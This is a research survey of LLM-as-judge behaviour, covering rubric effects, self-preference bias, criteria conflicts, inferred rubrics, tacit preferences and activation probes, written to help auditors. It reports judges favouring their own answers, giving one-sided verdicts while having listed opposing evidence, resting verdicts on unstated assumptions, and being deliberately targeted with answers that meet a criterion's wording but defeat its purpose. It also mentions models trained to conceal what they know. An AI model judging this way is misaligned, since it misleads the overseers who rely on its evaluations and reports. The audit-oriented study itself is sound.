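The rubric made every judge more accurate, but it moved the smallest judge's priorities further from the target. Improved accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a judge has adopted the priorities behind the rubric. For the two larger Qwen models, alignment with the target rose by about 14 and 20 points, so a short list of criteria can change a judge's priorities considerably.

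The fall for Qwen3.5-4B doesn't prove that it ignored the rubric, because the target includes all 87 attributes and the rubric listed only six. When Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to those six alone, its alignment with the full target was 57.30, slightly below the unaided judge's. A judge that used only those six attributes, with the formula's weights, would have scored about the same. The rubric also didn't specify how much each attribute should count, so the judge still had to weight them itself.

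Cao and colleagues also used each judge's original attribute readings, taken before it saw the rubric, to predict its overall verdicts. For all four judges, the predictions were 2.6 to 3.5 points less accurate once the judge had the rubric. The rubric may have changed how the judges read the answers. If it mentions empathy, for example, a judge could detect more empathy in the same answer. The rubric would then affect which qualities a judge detects as well as how much weight it gives them. Alternatively, the judges may have combined the attributes in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

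In some settings, a rubric has little effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank answers to medical questions with and without a rubric of five criteria. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs and on the best answer overall in 87.1% of cases. The judges may already have been using similar criteria, or they may have paid little attention to the rubric. An accurate description of a judge's criteria should produce agreement this high, but so would any rubric the judge ignored.

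Judges don't always follow the criteria they acknowledge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge wrote that one answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another example, both answers passed every check, and the judge chose between them on a point outside the rubric.

Recent models can similarly list evidence on both sides of a claim and still give a one-sided verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked judges to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, although it had listed opposing evidence for 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so for 23 of 33. The models may have considered the opposing evidence too weak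 to matter, but a reader couldn't have known that from the lists alone. Likewise, a rubric that a judge writes just before its verdict may not be enough to predict that verdict.

### Favoring its own answers

A judge can also depart from a rubric while appearing to follow every item. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges are more lenient toward their own answers when they only have to mark single criteria as met or unmet. It uses criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test, so that a judge's errors can be identified.

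The study counted how often each judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 8% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. The ratios were larger for code, at 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the test results correctly, so its high ratio comes from a small share of its verdicts, but those errors were heavily skewed in its own favor.

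Pombal and colleagues considered whether strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. They grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This doesn't rule out a blind spot that only GPT-5 has. If it misunderstands a programming problem, it may write faulty code and later approve the code for the same reason. It would then apply the right criterion with a mistaken belief about the code, like a pasta judge that looked for correctness but missed the error about the flame.

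A blind spot is a less natural explanation for the results on HealthBench, where many of the criteria are matters of opinion. The researchers had no certain answers for these criteria, so they used the majority vote of five judges as their reference. After they corrected for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than this reference did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

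No rubric in these tests gave extra credit to answers by the judge itself, so the written criteria did not fully describe what affected the verdicts. Writing the criteria down also did not stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their own medical answers an average of 1.22 places higher with the rubric and 1.26 places higher without it. Pombal and colleagues found that judging by criteria is less prone to this bias than choosing between two answers directly. They supplied the criteria, so their study doesn't show whether self-written rubrics would increase the bias. That seems possible, since a model could write criteria that suit its own style.

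### Testing a model's own rubric against another model's

A researcher could test whether a judge's rubric contains something specific to that judge by checking whether it predicts the judge's unaided verdicts better than another model's rubric does. She would first collect the judge's unaided verdicts on several thousand pairs, showing each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that stayed the same. She would then ask the judge and a second model for rubrics in new conversations, using the same prompt. A third model would apply each rubric to the pairs without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge chose.

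The reader is necessary because the judge could reach its usual verdict regardless of the rubric. The reader should mark each criterion separately, and a fixed formula should combine the marks. Otherwise the reader's own preferences could decide cases the rubric leaves open, since *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges reach verdicts even when a rubric doesn't determine the winner. The researcher should also measure how well the reader predicts the judge's verdicts without a rubric. If the reader agrees with 70% of them without the rubric and 72% with it, the rubric has added little.

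In a single comparison, the judge's rubric might predict its verdicts better than the other model's rubric just because the judge is better at writing rubrics. The researcher can correct for this by having both models judge and both write rubrics. The figures below are invented.

| Rubric written by | Predicts model A's verdicts | Predicts model B's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 70% |
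| Model B | 71% | 75% |

On average, a rubric predicts the verdicts of the model that wrote it 74.5% of the time and the other model's verdicts 70.5% of the time. The 4-point difference can't come from one model writing better rubrics or the other being easier to predict, because both averages include each model once as writer and once as judge. The test works best when the judges have clearly different priorities, as many did in Cao and colleagues' study, because even perfect descriptions of two judges that choose alike would be interchangeable.

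The researcher would also need many pairs. Suppose the two rubrics lead the reader to different choices on a fifth of them. For one judge, the margin of error on the difference between the two rubrics' accuracy would be about 2.6 percentage points with 1,147 pairs, the size of RubricBench, and about 1.2 with 5,000.

A limited search of preprints found no study that ran this test on self-written rubrics. In the closest comparison, by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations of single decisions helped predictors slightly more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. That advantage may not carry over to rubrics, because a rubric has to cover many decisions and is usually written in response to a prompt asking what should count.

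Kawabata and Sugawara compared rubrics written by different models. The Tulu 3 judge's average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% with rubrics from its own base model but rose to 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels, and the judge applied the rubrics itself. The larger model's rubrics were more helpful, but they didn't necessarily describe the small judge's preferences any better. To test that, a separate reader would have to apply the rubrics, and its verdicts would have to be compared with the judge's unaided verdicts instead of the labels.

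If the test found an advantage, researchers would probably disagree about what it meant. The objection that Song, Mahowald and Hu raised about similarity would apply here too. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think it shows awareness of their own processing. On his account, a judge might understand "clear" in its own way and use the word in that sense both when judging and when writing criteria. Its rubric could then predict its verdicts unusually well without the judge having examined how it chooses.

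To control for similarity, the researcher could fine-tune two copies of one model to have different priorities, then test whether each copy's rubric predicts its own verdicts better than the other copy's. She could also include a rubric that an outside model had inferred from a sample of the judge's verdicts. If the inferred rubric predicted new verdicts better than the judge's own rubric did, an auditor would do better to study the judge's choices than to ask for its criteria.

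The test could also separate the criteria a judge should use from those it does use. The researcher would ask the same judge for two rubrics, one stating how such answers ought to be graded and one describing what usually decides its choices. If the second rubric predicted the judge's unaided verdicts better, the judge could at least partly describe how its choices depart from its standards. If both predicted the verdicts equally well, asking for a description would have no advantage over asking for a standard.

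## What a list of criteria leaves out

The criteria in a self-written rubric can all be accurate and still not be enough to predict many of the judge's verdicts. The rubric may not specify how to choose between answers when the criteria conflict. It may also leave out part of the judge's preference because neither the model nor anyone else has found words for it.

### When criteria conflict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives an example of a conflict. A user asks, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass/fail criteria, and the table shows two ways of weighting them.

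| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost of travel | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the second, B wins by the same margin, and equal weights produce a tie. If the rubric allows all of these weights, a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still have no basis in the rubric for choosing between the answers.

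A rubric supports a verdict only if every permitted set of weights favors the same answer. The difference between the two scores, D, is the weighted sum w·d from the regression formula for fitted weights, so a positive value favors A. The rubric supports A if the smallest and largest values of D that the permitted weights can produce are both positive, and B if both are negative. In the campus example, D ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the rubric supports neither. If the only requirement is that every weight is positive, the rubric supports an answer only when that answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The formula assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, so a veto, such as never choosing an unsafe answer, needs a separate rule.

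A rubric that listed only correctness and completeness would have the same problem with the pasta answers, because the short answer is more correct and the long one covers more. Adding that correctness outweighs completeness would solve this problem. Without that addition, an auditor couldn't predict the verdict on the kind of pair that worries her.

The same study built a test set, TradeoffBench, to see whether judges respond correctly when a rubric does not determine which answer wins. It uses simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, and five criteria that a program can check, including correctness, completeness and concision. In the main experiment, the judges saw only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion, so they could not misjudge the answers themselves. The prompt told them to call any conflict "underdetermined" and forbade them to invent weights or count how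 many criteria each answer won.

Six open models, running without reasoning, were right about all 2,855 pairs that contained no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still chose a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, many of these choices changed with the order, so they reflected position rather than any view about the criteria. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, that answer was always ahead on more criteria. The models apparently fell back on counting criteria, which the prompt had forbidden and which amounts to giving them all equal weight. But the models had little other information to use, so they may not count criteria when they judge real answers.

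Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three models that reasoned before replying broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But this shows only that they could follow an explicit rule when someone else had already scored the answers. Most rubrics contain no such rule, and a judge normally has to score the answers too.

The researchers therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI reasoning model, the text of the answers. They showed it 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 cases. With the explicit rule in the prompt, it never chose a winner. When the prompt did not specify how to handle trade-offs, it chose a winner in 176 cases, although its own scores showed a conflict in all 400. In 119 of those 176 cases (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the extra assumption that had decided the verdict. The two prompts also required different output formats, which may explain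 some of the difference.

Choosing a winner is not a mistake when nothing in the prompt rules it out, and most developers want one. But an auditor could find nothing wrong with the rubric, the scores or the verdict and still not know why the judge chose that answer. GPT-6.1-sol stated its assumption more often when judging ordinary chatbot answers from the MultiPref dataset, doing so in 29 of the 36 cases in which it chose a winner despite reporting a conflict.

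Conflicts also seem to be less common in practice than in a test set designed to produce them. In HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons of chatbots, people compared two chatbots on four broad criteria and then chose an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one chatbot was rated at least as good on all four criteria and better on at least one, and the overall choice rarely contradicted this. By these ratings, at most 22% of the comparisons required a trade-off. The true figure could be higher if people tended to rate the chatbot they preferred higher on every criterion, as the judges in the study by Feuer and colleagues may have done for answers whose style they liked.

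### Asking a model for the weights

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for weights as well as criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of setting the weights, using six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and the same pass-or-fail marks from a Gemini model, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights for the methods that asked a model for them. The averages in the table count each set equally.

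| Source of the weights | Accuracy on RubricBench | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77.1% | 73.0% |
| Model gives a number for every criterion at once | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| Model gives each criterion a level of importance | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Formula reduces the weights of overlapping criteria | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| Model compares the criteria two at a time | 79.5% | 75.7% |

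Asking a model for numerical weights was barely better than weighting all the criteria equally, and on two of the six benchmarks it was worse. Rough levels such as "essential" and "important" worked better than numbers. A formula that gave overlapping criteria less weight did about as well as the levels, without needing a model to judge what mattered. So part of the benefit of weighting probably comes from not counting the same quality twice.

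In the most accurate method, the model compares two criteria at a time and either picks the more important one or marks them as equal. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it picks the same criterion both times. The preferred criterion should then have a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 2 and correctness is preferred to both completeness and brevity, which tie, then a weight of 0.5 for correctness and 0.25 for each of the others matches all three comparisons. For larger sets, the method puts the ratios in a table A and finds the weights w by solving Aw = λw for the largest possible λ. This gives the exact weights if the comparisons are consistent and a compromise if they aren't.

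Sometimes no set of weights can fit a model's comparisons, as when it ranks correctness above completeness, completeness above brevity, and brevity above correctness. The method measures how inconsistent the comparisons are and, if necessary, prompts the model to reconsider them once. Making all the comparisons in a single prompt reduced average accuracy to about 74%, so most of the improvement came from asking about one pair at a time.

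Yang and colleagues measured agreement with recorded preferences, and a different model applied the criteria, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1's weights describe its own verdicts. They also chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate its performance. Their results still give an auditor reason to distrust the weights in a self-written rubric, because the same model, given the same criteria, produced weights of different quality depending on how the researchers asked. The auditor would learn more by asking for comparisons in both orders and counting the reversals and cycles. If there are many, the model probably has no settled priorities.

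Weights fitted to actual choices can make a much larger difference, as they did for Sun and colleagues' bank of criteria. Those weights were trained to separate preferred answers from rejected ones by as wide a margin as possible.

A few choices may not be enough, though. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 MultiPref annotators to narrow the range of weights that could describe that person's choices. Two annotators' choices fitted no set of weights. Across the whole group, the narrower ranges settled 110 more comparisons out of 4,847, but 16 of the 106 checkable predictions were wrong. Where no trade-off was needed, fewer than 1% were wrong. An auditor can collect far more choices from a model than researchers usually can from one person, so she could narrow the range much further.

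### Inferring the criteria from choices

Researchers can also try to recover the criteria from choices. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles and a model gives feedback based on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by starting with the choices and looking for principles that would explain them.

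Their procedure has five steps. A language model reads pairs of answers, sees which one the annotator preferred, and proposes principles that could explain each choice. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the last step keeps the principles that agree best with the annotators' choices. To test the final list, the researchers put it in a judge's prompt and count how many new choices the judge reproduces.

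A judge might reproduce most of the annotators' choices without the list, because it already prefers the same answers. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested their method on reversed data, in which the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when given the inferred principles. The list must have contained information about the choices, since it led the judge to choose against its usual preferences.

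An inferred list can also include criteria that no one would put in a marking scheme. One principle told the judge to choose the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity." It matched people's choices in about 57% of the comparisons where it applied in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of public votes on chatbots. The tendency is weak, but it is the kind of influence that the pasta judge's rubric ruled out. Findeis and colleagues caution that the annotators may not have used any of the principles their method finds, and that different lists can explain the same choices equally well.

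Xie and colleagues added a check to each step. Their method, Auto-Rubric, writes a rubric for one pair of answers and tests whether a judge using it picks the preferred answer. If the judge picks the other one, Auto-Rubric revises the rubric, up to ten times. It then selects a varied set of these criteria and groups them under a few headings. After only 70 pairs, new criteria mostly repeated old ones. With the resulting rubric, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% on four benchmarks. On one of them, it beat a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

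In Xie and colleagues' own baseline, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% with no rubric, so the 70 pairs added less than three points. This suggests that most of the information needed to choose the better answer was already in the judge's parameters, which is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that human preferences are highly compressible.

Inferred rubrics do less well on messier data. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of producing them on four sets of preferences over chatbot answers. Auto-Rubric did best, at 68.7% averaged over three judges. Their own method improved from 65.0% to 68.6% after they removed criteria that distinguished the answers without favoring the preferred one. Length is a typical example, since it can differ in many pairs while the longer answer wins only half of them.

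They also tested how easily an answer could satisfy a criterion's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the real limit is 30. One model deliberately wrote such answers, and another checked whether they violated the purpose. These attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time against the original criteria and 36.0% after the team rewrote them, so a criterion's wording evidently leaves out much of what its author meant.

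### One list, several readings

Inferred rubrics may fail to reproduce choices because they contain the wrong criteria or because they don't specify how to apply the right ones. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by applying the same list in different ways. In one version, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In another, a model reported which answer each principle favored, and a program chose the answer with more votes.

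| Principles | Accuracy when a model applies the list | Accuracy by majority vote | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 64.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Refined principles | 65.5% | 64.6% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the two procedures reached opposite verdicts on more than a quarter of the pairs, averaged over three datasets and six models. Clifford and colleagues argue that a model reading the whole list fills its gaps with its own background preferences. That may make the model more accurate, but it also means the list explains less of the result. Refining the principles reduced the disagreement, so some of it came from vague or overly specific wording.

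Models also disagreed about how to apply individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which one it favored about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same judgment about 80% of the time when the researchers repeated the question. So much of the disagreement was noise, but some came from models interpreting the same words differently.

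People differ in the same way. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* predicted each MultiPref annotator's overall choices from that person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, using only comparisons where the criteria didn't conflict. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time. When the average scores of three other annotators were used instead, the error rate on the same comparisons rose to 28.8%. The rule for combining the criteria was the same and no trade-offs were involved, so the entire increase came from people scoring the answers differently.

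*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of image generation, makes the stronger claim that rubrics can "externalize" the knowledge of human preferences that a model already has. Using the rubrics made three judges 1.7 to 6.3 points better at predicting which images people preferred. But a model wrote the rubrics after seeing which image people had chosen in each labeled pair, and a check then rejected rubrics that did not lead to the same choice, so some of the improvement may have come from the labels. Even if the model already had all the relevant knowledge, it was knowledge of what people like. To infer a judge's own criteria, a researcher would have to replace the human labels with the judge's unaided verdicts.

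### Preferences that resist words

Better methods of discovering criteria might eventually explain every choice, or a list of criteria might always leave out part of a preference. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the missing part in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts, along with records of how people received them, such as which papers won prizes, which code a project accepted and which jokes got the most votes. The data cover seven fields and 42 prediction tasks.

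For each task, three models were trained to predict which texts people had preferred. Each model after the first was given all the information the previous one had, plus something more.

| Model | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| Verifiable | Results of programs that check the text, such as whether code passes its tests |
| Articulated | The same checks, plus a language model's scores on criteria written in words |
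| Full | The same checks and scores, plus the text itself |

The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the second and third models. The full model learns directly from examples of preferred and rejected texts, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described. Spangher and colleagues measure performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they calculate the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture as:

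articulated share = (AUC of articulated model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the articulated model had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the articulated model achieved 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance, which leaves a gap of 43%. The gap excludes preferences that neither model can predict, such as one voter's private taste.

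Written criteria missed the most in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34% to 39% of the predictable preference. They missed 8% to 28% across coding tasks and 8% to 26% across mathematics tasks, although developers often rely on automatic checks in these fields. Humor was easier to describe than the team had expected. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, and one of the most useful was whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal.

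The gap could simply mean that the researchers had not found enough criteria. To estimate what they had missed, they adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. They searched for criteria in rounds. If most of the proposals in the latest round are repeats, few useful criteria probably remain. The estimate of the improvement still to come is:

remaining improvement = G × μ / (1 − μ)

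Here G is the improvement from the latest round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. If the latest round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add about 0.001. In the Reddit task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. The method assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. When the team tested the estimates by stopping earlier searches partway, the later improvement stayed within the estimated limit in all 30 tests. The estimate could still miss a single rare but very important criterion.

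The team also tried rewording the criteria, using stronger judges, and combining the scores in more complicated ways, but none of these closed the gap. They then tried to remove patterns that predicted success without reflecting quality, such as when someone posted a story. This reduced the full model's advantage in the Reddit task but did not eliminate it.

Two people then read texts that the full model rated highly and the articulated model did not. They most often pointed to clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define well enough for a language model to score them reliably. Whether an idea is new also depends on what others in the field have written, which a judge reading one text at a time may not know.

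When the two models disagreed about which of a group of papers would be heavily cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the articulated model. The criteria tended to capture less when more people took part in a decision. In peer review, they captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, which a few judges award, and 58% for citations, which depend on a whole community.

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but it is still only the part of the full model's success that their criteria fail to reproduce. No expert wrote a rubric specifically for the study, so a good editor might have supplied criteria that the automatic searches missed. The labels are also imperfect measures of preference, since people cite papers for many reasons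 besides quality. The team also trained each full model only once, so the results for the smallest datasets are uncertain.

### What a judge cannot name and what it leaves out

These percentages describe human preferences, so an auditor can't simply apply them to a model. Many of the labels combine the decisions of a whole community, whereas a judge is a single evaluator. The judge's gap may be smaller if it follows the same pattern as the gaps in the study.

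The full model is a language model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, and it has preferences in the sense that it ranks some texts above others. When Spangher and colleagues tried to reconstruct its scores from the written criteria, the reconstructed scores had a correlation of only 0.56 with the originals. A model can therefore learn a preference that current methods can't fully put into words. The team did not ask the full model what it preferred, so the result doesn't show whether it could have described the missing part better than the automatic searches did.

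The gap should be easier to measure for a judge than for people, because researchers can rerun a judge. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 93% of pairs after researchers reverse the order of the answers and slightly reword the prompt, and the best available criteria predict 82% of its verdicts. Those criteria then miss about 11 points of consistent behavior. The 93% is invented, but the 82% is close to what Cao and colleagues achieved with 87 attributes. Some of that gap could come from combining the right criteria in the wrong way, so researchers would also have to try more flexible formulas, as Spangher and colleagues did.

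A preference for length would not normally be part of this gap, because length is easy to name and a program can measure it. If the pasta judge leaves length out of its rubric, the reason must be either a limit on what the judge can report or the way the researcher asked. She could tell which with two tests.

| Situation | Effect of adding the criterion to an outsider's list | Judge's reply when asked about it directly |
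|---|---|---|
| The judge could name the criterion but left it out | Predictions improve | Accurate |
| Others can name the criterion, but the judge can't report it | Predictions improve | Inaccurate |
| Nobody has named the criterion | There is nothing to add yet | There is no question to ask yet |

In the first situation, a better prompt may be enough, such as one that asks for a description instead of a standard. The researcher should also ask about qualities that don't affect the judge's verdicts, because a judge that agrees with every suggestion would otherwise appear to pass. In the second, the judge is more like the early copy of Qwen3-32B, which chose by its trained weights but could not report them. An inaccurate reply doesn't prove that a model can't report its criteria, though, since developers can train a model to conceal what it knows, as they did with the models in AuditBench.

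A vague word can blur the line between named and unnamed criteria, because it can stand for almost anything. A judge could write that it prefers "the more insightful answer," and this might be true of every verdict it gives, even if other readers can't tell which answers it will find insightful. A researcher could check how informative the wording is by having another model apply the criterion. If that model's choices match the judge's, the wording conveys the preference. If only the judge can apply the criterion successfully, the rubric gives an auditor a label for the preference but doesn't let the auditor predict the judge's choices.

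## What a judge's activations contain beyond its verdict

A judge's activations may contain traces of preferences that nobody has put into words, as well as information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In the pasta case, the activations may have contained information about the mistake regarding the flame, but other features outweighed it. Researchers can use probes to test whether such information is present, but they need further experiments to show whether the judge used it.

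### How researchers train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a judge's activations indicate which of two answers is correct. She runs the judge on several thousand pairs for which she already knows the correct answer. For each pair, she records the activations at one layer just before the verdict, which gives her a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. She then fits a logistic regression:

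P(A is correct) = s(b + w·h)

The regression leaves the judge unchanged. Its formula has the same form as the one for fitted weights, but it takes activations as inputs and predicts the researcher's labels instead of the judge's verdicts.

A high score means little without controls. With thousands of numbers per pair, a regression can find a pattern that fits almost any labels, so she has to test the probe on pairs it hasn't seen. She should also train a probe on shuffled labels. If that probe beats chance on new pairs, the procedure is flawed. She then has to rule out shortcuts. If the correct answer is usually the shorter one, a probe that detects only length will do well, so she needs to remove the influence of length or test on pairs of equal length.

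A probe could also compute the answer itself from detailed information about the text in the activations. Simple linear probes reduce this risk because they can compute very little. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) adds a comparison with a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers. If a probe does equally well on the encoder's numbers, its success is not evidence of anything specific to the model under study.

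### Decoding, influence and use

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims about a judge's activations. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Activations have causal influence if editing them changes the verdict. Causal use is the stronger claim that the judge relied on the information when it reached its own verdict.

A probe might detect the mistake about the flame from the pasta judge's activations even if the mistake had no effect on the verdict. A researcher might also change the verdict by adding a large amount of activity in the direction the probe found. That would show that later layers respond to a large change in that direction, but a change that large may never occur when the judge reads real answers. To test whether the judge uses the information, she could take pairs in which it chose the correct answer,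 remove only the information about the mistake from its activations, and see whether the verdict changed.

### Fifty judges on a misleading benchmark

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can identify the answer that follows an instruction. In the adversarial part, the worse answer looks better. They trained a probe for each judge on human labels.

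| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, one order of answers | 0.483 |
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probes on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| Probes after removing nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Always choosing the shorter answer does almost as well as the probes, so much of their 0.846 accuracy could come from length. The team used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. Accuracy fell to 0.686, which was still higher than with shuffled labels for all 50 judges. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684, compared with 0.482 for the verdicts. The 0.686 figure is a better estimate than 0.846 of what the activations add, although an unmeasured surface feature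 could account for part of it.

The advantage was smaller on average across eight benchmarks. A simpler probe, which reads one number from each layer, had an average accuracy of 0.694, compared with 0.577 for the verdicts. Averaging the verdicts over both orders of the answers raises their accuracy to 0.625, so about two-fifths of the probe's 0.117 gain requires no access to activations. The gain was 0.28 on LLMBar and 0.22 on RewardBench 2, but only 0.02 on JudgeBench and 0.01 on HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot replies. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts. Weaker judges benefited more: the gain was about 0.15 for the weakest quarter and 0.06 for the strongest.

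The gains tended to be larger on benchmarks where length alone better predicts the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that reading activations helps when surface features mislead the verdict. But part of the correlation may come from the probes using length themselves, since a classifier given only the answers' lengths beat the simpler probe on LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

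On this account, activations should offer no advantage when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because the judge has no second answer to compare for length or position. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages, each with only 80 human scores. But the judges' own scores were almost uncorrelated with the human ratings (−0.006 and 0.013), and so were the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053). The result fits Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation, but it would also occur if the judges could not assess these answers at all.

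A probe can be useful even if the judge never used the information the probe finds. In one experiment, the team trained small models on labeled LLMBar preferences and tested how often they agreed with people on new pairs. A model trained on a judge's verdicts scored 0.463, one trained on the probe's predictions 0.787, and one trained on human labels 0.825. A developer with a few hundred human labels might reasonably use a probe to label more training data, but an auditor would learn little from it about how the judge chooses.

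### Where an edit changes the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how early in a judge's layers the verdict forms. They ran judges on pairs of answers, then ran them again with the answers swapped. They then repeated the original run, replacing the activations at one depth with those from the swapped run. In the median judge, this first changed the verdict on most pairs 58% of the way through the layers. With the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, the eventual verdict first became readable 91% of the way through. In a 40-layer model, these depths are about layers 23 and 36.

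In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the edits took effect at an earlier layer than the one where the verdict became readable. These figures are rough because the team tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. Still, the middle layers apparently contain enough information to determine the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the output step can't yet decode. The experiment doesn't identify the criterion behind the verdict, because the replaced activations carry whatever information the judge had encoded, including any about correctness or length.

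Narrower edits are more informative. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. When the team switched off the heads most responsible for position bias, the bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. When the team removed the part of the activations that represented length, measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11. A common method estimates which components matter without editing them, but its estimates correlated weakly (0.31) with the results of the edits. Researchers should therefore confirm such estimates by switching components off, as Atkinson and colleagues did when they compared choosing with reporting.

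Removing information already present in a judge's activations is a better test of whether the judge uses it than adding a strong push is. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that many judges use length and position. An auditor could make the same edit to the pasta judge, whose rubric gives no credit for length. If removing the length information changed its verdicts, she would have evidence against the rubric that doesn't depend on any written explanation.

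The evidence that judges use the information found by the probes is much weaker. Removing the length bias did not change judges' agreement with the human labels. Agreement should have risen if the judges had assessed the answers correctly and a preference for length had outweighed that assessment. Judges whose verdicts changed at earlier layers also gained no more from probes than others did. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that the preference information is decodable and that activations influence the verdict, and they avoid writing that "the judge knows" the right answer.

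### Whose preference a probe finds

The probe's signal does not show latent preference knowledge, meaning that the judge preferred the right answer but failed to choose it, because the human labels determine which preference the probe is trained to predict. If a researcher reversed every label and trained the probe again, the weights w would change sign and the accuracy would stay the same. The activations would then appear to contain the opposite preference just as clearly. Since activations contain information about punctuation, a probe could also learn to predict the choices of someone who likes semicolons, even if the judge had no preference for them.

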